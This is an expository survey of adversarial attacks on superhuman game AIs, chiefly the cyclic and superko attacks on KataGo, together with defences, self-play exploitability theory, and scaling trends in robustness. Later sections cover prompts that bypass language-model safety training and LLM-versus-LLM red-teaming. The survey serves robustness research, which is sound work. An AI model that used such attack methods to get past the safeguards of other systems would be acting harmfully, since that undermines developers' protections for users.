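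### Altered positions are a different attack

In 2022, Lan and colleagues published a different kind of attack on KataGo. They added two chosen moves to an existing position, which made KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. The added moves hardly changed KataGo's own estimate of the winning chances with 800 visits, so they had not simply made the position harder to win.

Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could use Lan and colleagues' attack in a real game. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board position, and the altered record shows KataGo playing a poor move that it did not choose. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could instead make it resign. Lan and colleagues show that KataGo with little search misjudges some positions close to normal ones. The cyclic attack shows more about how KataGo can fail in a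 real game, because the adversary has to bring about the bad position through legal moves while KataGo chooses its own.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 400 games against a May 2023 network with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board.

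In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme and two further defences. They trained new attackers against each, so all the attacks in the table are adaptive. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the victim's. The first row is the result from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Won by attacker | Compute share |
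|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, May 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
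| | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Cyclic, "stalling" | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Seeded positions.** Wu kept adding positions to the self-play training as players found new forms of the attack, until a few tenths of a per cent of games started from them. This worked well against known attacks. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of games by building larger, longer rings. They started from an existing adversary and used 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim.

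Over nine rounds, the second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve KataGo's ordinary skill. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker, though it rarely reached 100%.

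After nine rounds, the defended KataGo network could beat all nine attackers it had trained against, which were the original cyclic adversary and eight new ones. A ninth new attacker, which the network had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. This attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. The defence slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but the program was still clearly superhuman.

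Over the nine rounds, the attackers needed 5,114 GPU-days of training to find attacks, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days the defenders needed to learn to stop them. The defenders' advantage was limited because learning to stop one kind of ring did not teach KataGo to handle the next.

Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer* from scratch by self-play to find out whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness. KataGo's main networks at the time were convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the board and combine local patterns step by step. A vision transformer divides the board into patches and can relate distant patches directly. The researchers estimate that theirs reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

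The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After more training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution alone therefore does not explain the weakness. A much deeper transformer might do better, but this one also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the network has much less distance to cover.

The compute shares depend on what we count. The 467% figure is so high because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker's total includes all the compute used on the original cyclic adversary. The attacker's training beyond that took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's. For the nine-round defence, the victim's total includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers. Excluding that compute raises the ninth attacker's share from 26% to about 33%.

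Attackers still won often against all three defences at high visits, but the attacks became harder. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended network at ten million visits, whereas the best attacks on the December 2023 and nine-round networks won less than half at only 65,536 visits.

Pelrine also tried to copy some of the new attacks by hand. The large-ring attack beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Another cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even with 65,536 visits.

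### The gift attack and the effect of search

The gift attack relies on the *superko* rule rather than a ring. This rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the position so that doing so would break the superko rule. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

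This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success fell steeply above about 1,000 visits. The "atari" and "stalling" attacks on the nine-round network also became less effective, winning only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. The "atari" attack leaves many of its own stones one move from capture while it builds the trap, and the "stalling" attack begins by passing several times.

These attackers used slightly more search than their victims, 600 visits to 512, but this does not explain most of their success. When Tseng and colleagues cut the attackers' search to 64 visits, the attackers still won between 55% and 91% of games. With no search at all, they won between 13% and 29%.

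The gift attack weakens as KataGo searches more because it depends on a short sequence. KataGo has to look only two or three moves ahead to see the problem, so a somewhat deeper search finds it. The attack also works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to choose the bad move, but not enough to see the reply. Pelrine could make the attack work against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so an adversary can hide the danger from a deeper search by setting a longer trap.

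A network may still be vulnerable at high visits even if one attack wins less often as visits increase. The nine-round network beat the "atari" and "stalling" attackers almost every time at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker won 59% of its games at that setting. All three attackers had trained only against networks using 512 visits or fewer. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

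### Why KataGo misjudges these positions

Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. To evaluate a group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can return to its starting point. If the network does not detect that it has already counted those stones, it will add their liberties again and rate a ring in serious danger as very safe.

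Experiments that break the ring support part of this explanation. Tseng and colleagues built a position on the 11-by-11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, their vision transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to open the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on KataGo and found that closing a ring strongly affects a few signals in the network's 26th layer. Training on cyclic positions changed the same signals. These results show that the networks respond wrongly to the ring shape itself, but they do not prove that double counting is the cause.

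Wu also thinks each defence fails against a new attack because rings vary widely and self-play rarely produces them. Rings can differ in size, number of eyes, number of liberties, and whether the groups inside and outside them are alive, so there are a huge number of possible combinations. Ordinary fights between groups also vary enormously, but self-play produces them constantly. What the network learns from those fights does not carry over well enough to rings. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges, and training KataGo on that one leaves many others that it still misjudges.

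Wu explains the gift attack differently. Which superko rule is used makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the one in the gift attack are fairly common in real games and usually harmless, because the moves came in a different order. Wu found that the network's estimates for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and missed the rare case in which the rule reverses the result. This weakness is much narrower than the cyclic one, which may be why added training positions removed it so completely. The old gift attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

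### How strong is KataGo now?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. He began with two stones on the board, a handicap worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that the second win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

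The match shows that the best human can sometimes beat KataGo from a large head start when KataGo has little time to think, but not that they are equal on even terms. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts Shin's winning chances at the start of the last game at 99%, so KataGo's one win is arguably better evidence of its strength than its two losses are of weakness. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that it is fairly small when measured in handicap stones.

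Shin does not appear to have used a cyclic attack. In the second game he chose a long, complicated opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead. In the third, both players mostly competed for territory without a major fight. Pelrine won in a different way, beating a KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Shin, a far stronger player, needed to receive a two-stone handicap.

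The published adaptive attacks cover KataGo's networks from June 2022 to May 2024. In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software would have needed extra work. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. There seem to be no published adaptive attacks on the networks of 2025 and 2026, including the transformers.

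The newer networks could be more robust, because they are stronger and Wu had added more cyclic positions to the training data. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, and so was a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that another team tested in 2024. The hybrid did handle a fixed set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size. A fair test would train a new attacker against each new network and measure its win rate at several levels of search. If the old attackers failed, that would show only that KataGo had learned to stop those particular attacks.

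## Why do strong game-playing agents keep such weaknesses?

KataGo and most other strong game programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. In theory, this training can produce a policy that no opponent beats on average, which would rule out exploits like the cyclic attack. In practice, training stops long before that point and teaches an agent little about positions it would never choose to enter. Simulated robots, poker programs and agents for small board games have similar gaps, so the problem is not limited to Go.

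### Why self-play should remove exploits

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and let $f(\pi', \pi)$ be the average result of policy $\pi'$ against policy $\pi$. If the players take each side equally often, $f(\pi', \pi) = -f(\pi, \pi')$, so every policy scores zero against itself. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent. If some other policy could beat that copy, the agent could still improve by moving towards it. A perfect training algorithm would therefore stop only when

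$$f(\pi', \pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

A policy that satisfies this condition is an *equilibrium* policy, and its exploitability is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who is not at equilibrium can be exploited. Suppose the player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the player loses 0.1 points per round on average. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.1 points per round. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

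But self-play may never converge. An agent that always switches to the best reply to its latest version will move from this mixture to constant paper, then to scissors, to rock and back to paper. Each version beats the one before, but each has an exploitability of 1. The average over all versions is much less exploitable. After 100 such versions, the agent has used one move 34 times and the other two 33 times each, and a player who mixed the moves in those proportions would lose at most 0.01 per round on average.

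*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) uses an algorithm that builds on this idea and whose averaged strategies provably converge to equilibrium. Timbers and colleagues report that a related method reached an exploitability of about 0.00001 in Leduc poker after 1,000 rounds of computation. But Leduc is small enough for an algorithm to revisit every decision in every round, which is impossible in Go.

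### What training leaves out

An equilibrium policy needs a good answer to everything an opponent might do, including moves that look foolish, but self-play mostly produces positions that arise when both sides play like the agent. Suppose an opponent can set a trap with ten particular moves, each of which the agent would play 10% of the time. A game of self-play then contains all ten with probability $10^{-10}$, so the trap has only about a 1% chance of appearing even once in 100 million games, while an attacker can play those ten moves in every game.

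The network has to generalise to positions it has not seen, and its mistakes there can be self-perpetuating. If it wrongly rates a line of play as bad, the agent avoids that line and never plays the games that would correct the rating.

An agent can also forget what it learned early in training. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the self-play program for Go, chess and shogi, that they had trained themselves. In the 2022 version of the study, their attacker won 90% of Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and the attacker won under the computer scoring rules, although it would have lost under human conventions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the network had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that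 passing there loses.

Search did not reliably correct this error. The network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not examine it until the end of the game, then rated it as a certain win. In one position, the search eventually lowered its estimate of the chance of winning after a pass to 0.23. But the program plays the move it has examined most often, and by then it had examined the pass so many times that it passed anyway.

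Researchers can measure how far a strong agent is from perfect play when a game has an exact solution. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. The researchers compared the agents' moves with an exact solver's in 60 games of self-play per setting and in 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves. They also trained some agents partly on the solver's moves.

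| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves, full games | Best moves, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
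| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

On the larger Chomp board, the agent that learned from the solver made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. A tester who watched only the full games would have concluded that it played perfectly.

These figures count departures from perfect play, not losses to an attacker. In Connect Four, the solver ranks faster wins higher, so some moves counted as mistakes may still have led to a win. Chomp has no draws, however, and the agents trained only by self-play made a losing first move in every game, so an opponent using the solver could have beaten them whenever they moved first. The same kind of agent played the sample games perfectly on square boards, where the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Self-play may find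 such a simple rule more easily than the irregular strategy that rectangular boards require.

### Do weaknesses fade as skill rises?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that the set of all policies for a game is shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height. The width at each height represents how many policies of similar skill beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. The top is widest at modest skill and narrows towards perfect play. If real games have this shape, an agent that becomes strong enough avoids most of these cycles.

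Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in Go, the wide part contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, each of which beats the one before, with the first beating the last. In the proof, each policy uses its opening moves to encode a number, and a fixed table then determines from the two numbers which side must lose on purpose. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling while either side can still win or lose. Because these policies lose on purpose, the proof does not show whether long cycles exist among policies that try to win.

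Evidence about players who do try to win mostly fits the hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in nine games, using computer-generated policies. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) tested the hypothesis on more than a billion games between human players. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and became rarer at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern among human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

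But these tests could easily miss the kind of weakness an adversary exploits. The human studies group players by rating, so a trick that works against one player disappears in the group's average. Human players also try to beat many opponents, whereas the Go adversary had unlimited practice against a single opponent that never changed.

The Go results contradict the strict version of the hypothesis, in which policies fall into layers, every policy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so all three would have to share a layer. Policies can lose to others in their own layer, so a layer that includes both amateurs and superhuman programs would not protect KataGo from weak opponents.

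A weaker version of the claim may still be right. Skill does predict results between players who haven't trained specifically against each other, and cycles must disappear at perfect play, because no strategy beats it on average. But a program that is stronger than any human may still be far from perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that training can produce very weak policies that still beat their assigned opponents, and suggested that such cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people.

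### Is Go special?

Some of KataGo's weaknesses depend on features of Go, such as large rings of stones and the superko rule, but the underlying problem also appears in games without them. The simulated humanoids that Gleave and colleagues defeated had also learned by self-play, and the adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims. In one game, a runner had to get past an adversarial blocker that fell to the ground. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time, although it did worse against normal blockers. The adversary had therefore won mainly by changing what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it. These results show that the weakness is not unique to Go, but the humanoids were not exceptionally skilled, so the results do not show that it persists at superhuman strength in other games.

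The evidence from chess is thin. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained could beat a version of their chess agent trained for 50,000 updates, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go with their curriculum. The chess agent was also far weaker than the best chess programs, so this experiment shows little about whether those programs have similar weaknesses.

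Poker programs were exploitable even though many of their designers were aiming for equilibrium. Lisý and Bowling (2017) tested them with *local best response*, a method that estimates a program's likely cards from its bets, looks a few actions ahead and evaluates the outcome by assuming that the program will call every later bet. According to Timbers and colleagues, it could exploit a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Many such programs had solved a simplified game with grouped hands and a few allowed bet sizes. Their guarantee applied only to that simplified game, and an opponent could leave it by betting an amount it did not include.

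Local best response also gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compared it with their own learned attacker on simple poker strategies whose exploitability was known. They measured exploitability in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found 5.69 of a possible 8.80, while the learned attacker found 8.71. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 2.31 of a possible 2.33, while the learned attacker found only 1.61. Using only one of these methods would have badly underestimated how exploitable one of the players was.

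### Training against many opponents

Developers can reduce such gaps by training an agent against a population of varied opponents instead of only its own latest version. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions. If the population contains an entire layer of the spinning top and each new policy has to beat every member, the new policy can't belong to that layer, because it would have to beat itself. It must therefore come from a higher layer. However, the population may have to be astronomically large where the top is wide. In a simplified training experiment based on their chess data, Sanjaya and colleagues found that progress improved abruptly once the population was large enough.

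DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a *league* of agents. Some of these were *exploiters*, whose only task was to find weaknesses in the others. The main agents then trained against the exploiters.

A league protects an agent only against weaknesses that its exploiters find. KataGo's nine-round defence worked in a similar way, and the defended network still lost often to an attacker it had not played before. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale when they retrained a humanoid against one adversary. The humanoid resisted that adversary, but a newly trained one could still beat it.

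### Damping the cycles

Another approach changes the training algorithm so that self-play moves towards equilibrium instead of cycling through strategies. This matters most in games with hidden information, where a predictable player reveals what it knows and good play usually requires some randomness. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) say in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that AlphaZero-style search cannot minimise exploitability in such games.

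The board game Stratego is a demanding test because each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned by self-play designed to approach an equilibrium. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a stronger program, Ataraxos. Nature published the result in 2026, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026).

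Before each move, Ataraxos adjusts its policy by solving

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The $\beta$ term keeps each step small. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards $\rho$, which picks moves almost at random. Training uses the same two penalties.

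Rock-paper-scissors shows why both are useful. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against a copy of this player, rock is worth 0, paper 0.1 and scissors −0.1. Switching to the best reply, which is always playing paper, raises exploitability from 0.1 to 1. A small step with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ gives roughly 40% rock, 33% paper and 27% scissors, and exploitability still rises, to 0.13. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the step gives 38%, 33% and 29%, and exploitability falls to 0.09.

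In most games, random play is not an equilibrium, so the pull towards it has to weaken as training goes on. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening it too quickly brought fast early gains but left the agent predictable and often easy to exploit. When they removed the $\beta$ term from the search, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The search simulates the opponent with the program's own network, and without that penalty the search chose moves that worked only against that network's quirks.

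### How hard has anyone tried to beat Ataraxos?

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He won one, drew four and lost 15. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win, so he had good reason to look for a weakness he could exploit repeatedly. DeepNash's best-known result, 42 wins in 50 online games, came from a weaker test, because its opponents did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost nine, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

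Nobody appears to have published an attack on Ataraxos by an opponent trained to beat it. Niemeijer's games are good evidence that a top player can't quickly find a large weakness, but they don't rule one out. In Go, strong players had studied superhuman programs for years before a trained adversary exposed how badly KataGo handled rings. Damped self-play should leave fewer gaps, but Ataraxos trained on only 163 million games and Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces, so the network must also generalise.

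The experiment seems feasible, since the code is public and Sokota and colleagues trained the program for less than $8,000. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden numbers. Solly learned with the same equilibrium-seeking method as DeepNash. The researchers froze versions of Solly and trained a separate attacker for each seat at the table. The attackers did well against a version that had trained for only 10,000 steps.

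### When a loss is not an exploit

In games with hidden information, an attacker's wins don't necessarily reveal a weakness, because even a perfect player sometimes loses to a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins a third of the rounds against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, but gains nothing on average.

Obscuro, the program that Zhang and Sandholm built for *Fog of War chess*, is a more realistic example. In this game, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. White can advance a pawn and then bring out the queen to attack the black king along a diagonal. If Black has opened that diagonal and does not guard against an attack it cannot see, White wins on the third move. Obscuro occasionally loses this way, so a beginner who memorised the line could eventually beat a program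 that won 16 of 20 games against the world's top-ranked player. Zhang and Sandholm think taking this risk is probably part of optimal play, because guarding against every attack has drawbacks too.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its agent for Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information, lost 67 of 256 games to one of the two strongest human players. The agent still came first in all ten weekly rankings while it played on the public server. The losses alone do not show that the human had found an exploit.

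In a game with hidden information or chance, an attacker who wants to demonstrate a weakness has to score more on average than the value of the game, which is the expected score when both sides play perfectly. When Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, played 10,000 games against itself, White scored 57.5%, so an opponent playing White would have to score clearly more than that. Small exploits take many games to detect. Telling a true score of 55% from one of 50% takes about 400 games, since the margin of error (two standard errors) is then about 5 percentage points. With 20 games, the margin is about 22 points. Go has no hidden information or chance, so a single loss from a winning position proves that the program made a mistake.

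## Does greater capability bring robustness by default?

More capable systems usually cope better with strange or damaged inputs and are often harder to attack. But greater capability alone has not yet rid any complex system of exploits, and the largest gains against optimised attacks have come from dedicated defence work.

People who expect robustness to come with capability can mean three things: that capability removes exploits, that it increases the resources needed to find them, or that the resources needed grow faster than attackers' resources do. These resources include computing power, money and AI models that help with the search. The difference matters because an exploit that takes twice the resources to find still exists, and the increase offers no protection if attackers' resources have tripled.

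### Would a good enough agent have no exploits?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe an argument that greater capability removes exploits. They call it dubious and don't name anyone who makes it. The argument is that a superintelligent system would not misread a picture because of a tiny change to its pixels, since a system that did would not be superintelligent, so making AI more intelligent would solve the problem.

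Game theory gives a better reason to expect more capable agents to be more robust. In two-player games such as Go, a perfect player cannot be exploited, so exploits must disappear by the time an agent plays perfectly. According to the spinning-top hypothesis, they should become rarer well before then.

Developers mostly measure capability by average performance, but an attacker can keep steering an agent into situations that almost never occur in ordinary play. Improving an agent therefore removes exploits only if it eliminates the mistakes an attacker can cause, rather than just making them rare in ordinary play.

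A large gain in average performance can bring only a small gain in robustness. Ford and colleagues give a formula, only approximate for real classifiers, that links a classifier's error rate on noisy images to the distance between the clean image and the nearest error. According to the formula, cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the nearest error only 60% further from the clean image. To push it as far away as a typical noisy version of a small colour image, the error rate would have to fall to roughly $10^{-669}$.

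Tseng and colleagues chose Go as a test because it should favour robustness. The attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit. Trained attackers still beat every defended network, so superhuman strength is not enough to remove exploits. The experiments can't show how much closer to perfect play a program would have to come to remove them.

### Larger image models

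The clearest link between size and robustness comes from image classifiers. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 of them, with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration. Averaged over six kinds of alteration, the rate in per cent followed

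$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(x),$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters. The formula gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate by only 3.2 percentage points. Larger models usually train on more data, and when the researchers separated the two influences, nearly all of the benefit came from size.

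Most of these alterations were ordinary changes, such as random shifts in colour and brightness, patterned masks, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects, rather than optimised attacks. The study therefore mainly shows that larger classifiers handle such changes better. The trend can't continue unchanged beyond about 35 billion parameters, where the formula predicts a rate of zero. Factors other than size also mattered. DINOv2-G, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, had a rate of 10.3%, about half what the formula predicts, and Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of its training data.

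In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on robustness tests with their general capability and found that the relationship depended heavily on the test. The correlation was 98% on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of natural photographs that earlier classifiers often misclassified. It was −42% under projected gradient descent, an optimised attack that computes a new change for each image, so more capable classifiers were, if anything, easier to attack. A fixed set of hard images tests whether new models have overcome the weaknesses of old ones, but it doesn't search for the new model's own weaknesses, as an optimised attack does.

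For language models, the correlation between capability and robustness was between 46% and 82% on older collections of adversarial questions, but between −28% and −43% on prompts meant to bypass safety training. These figures are from an earlier generation of models, and developers have since put much more work into defending them. In that generation, greater capability did not by itself make models robust to prompts meant to bypass their safety training.

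### A theorem about capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved that capacity helps in a simplified setting. Their theorem concerns *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Each task is a list of $d$ hidden weights. The model sees $N$ examples of inputs and noisy weighted sums, then has to predict the sum for a new input. An adversary can shift the distribution of tasks by up to $\rho$, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model's expected loss under the worst shift then satisfies

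$$\mathcal{R}_\rho \le \mathcal{L}_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss without an attack, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The measure of capacity is $m$, the size of each attention head, the part of the model that relates pieces of the prompt to one another. When the term with $m$ dominates, the tolerable shift grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so a model needs four times the capacity to tolerate twice the shift.

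The next term does not contain $m$, so adding capacity cannot reduce it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu give $C_2 = 1/2$. With 16 examples and an allowed extra loss of 0.1, this term alone reaches the limit at $\rho = 0.89$. Above that value, the formula cannot guarantee that the extra loss stays within 0.1, however large the model is.

The proof also assumes that the model has a single layer of linear attention, which is simpler than the attention in ordinary language models, and that tasks are drawn from a normal distribution. Whether the square-root law holds for deep models with standard attention is still an open question. The theorem covers shifts in the mix of tasks, which only loosely model a person writing hostile prompts.

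Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 real language models by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 for one with 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated a slightly larger share (0.60) than the 7-billion one (0.57).

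A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong must be using something other than the examples, so part of this robustness probably reflects prior knowledge. Across all 21 models, the share of wrong examples a model could tolerate correlated at 0.90 with its accuracy on unaltered prompts. Models that could not do the task were counted as having no robustness, which makes it hard to separate robustness from ordinary competence.

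### Attack and defence as language models grow

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the claims about the resources required more directly. They attacked text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families of language models.

Without defence training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not others. When the task was judging film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When it was detecting spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When it was comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

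Larger models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. Even here, the benefit of size may therefore depend on work on defences.

Attackers always needed more computing power against larger models, partly because each step of an attack runs the model, which takes more computation when the model is larger. Attacks on Pythia also took more steps as the models grew, which suggests that exploits were harder to find. Attacks on Qwen2.5 took about the same number of steps at every size.

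Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power. Where they started out more robust, they kept that advantage but did not increase it. They also stayed more robust when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different part of the input, though no model resisted attacks reliably when the text's position changed completely.

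To compare the two sides, let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training and $A$ the power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling $D$ would raise $A$ by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computing power would succeed more often than before. Howe and colleagues found $s$ below 1 at every size they studied, which means attackers gain when both sides increase their computing power at the same rate.

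Larger models had a higher $k$, so the same amount of defence compute forced attackers to use more compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. This is the best argument that capability will outpace attackers, but it is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers and applies to models with adversarial training. $D$ also excludes the compute needed to build a larger model.

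Attackers can use better models too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is good evidence that making a target more capable makes its exploits harder to find for an attacker whose own ability stays the same. But if attackers switch to a model as capable as the target, much of that protection should disappear.

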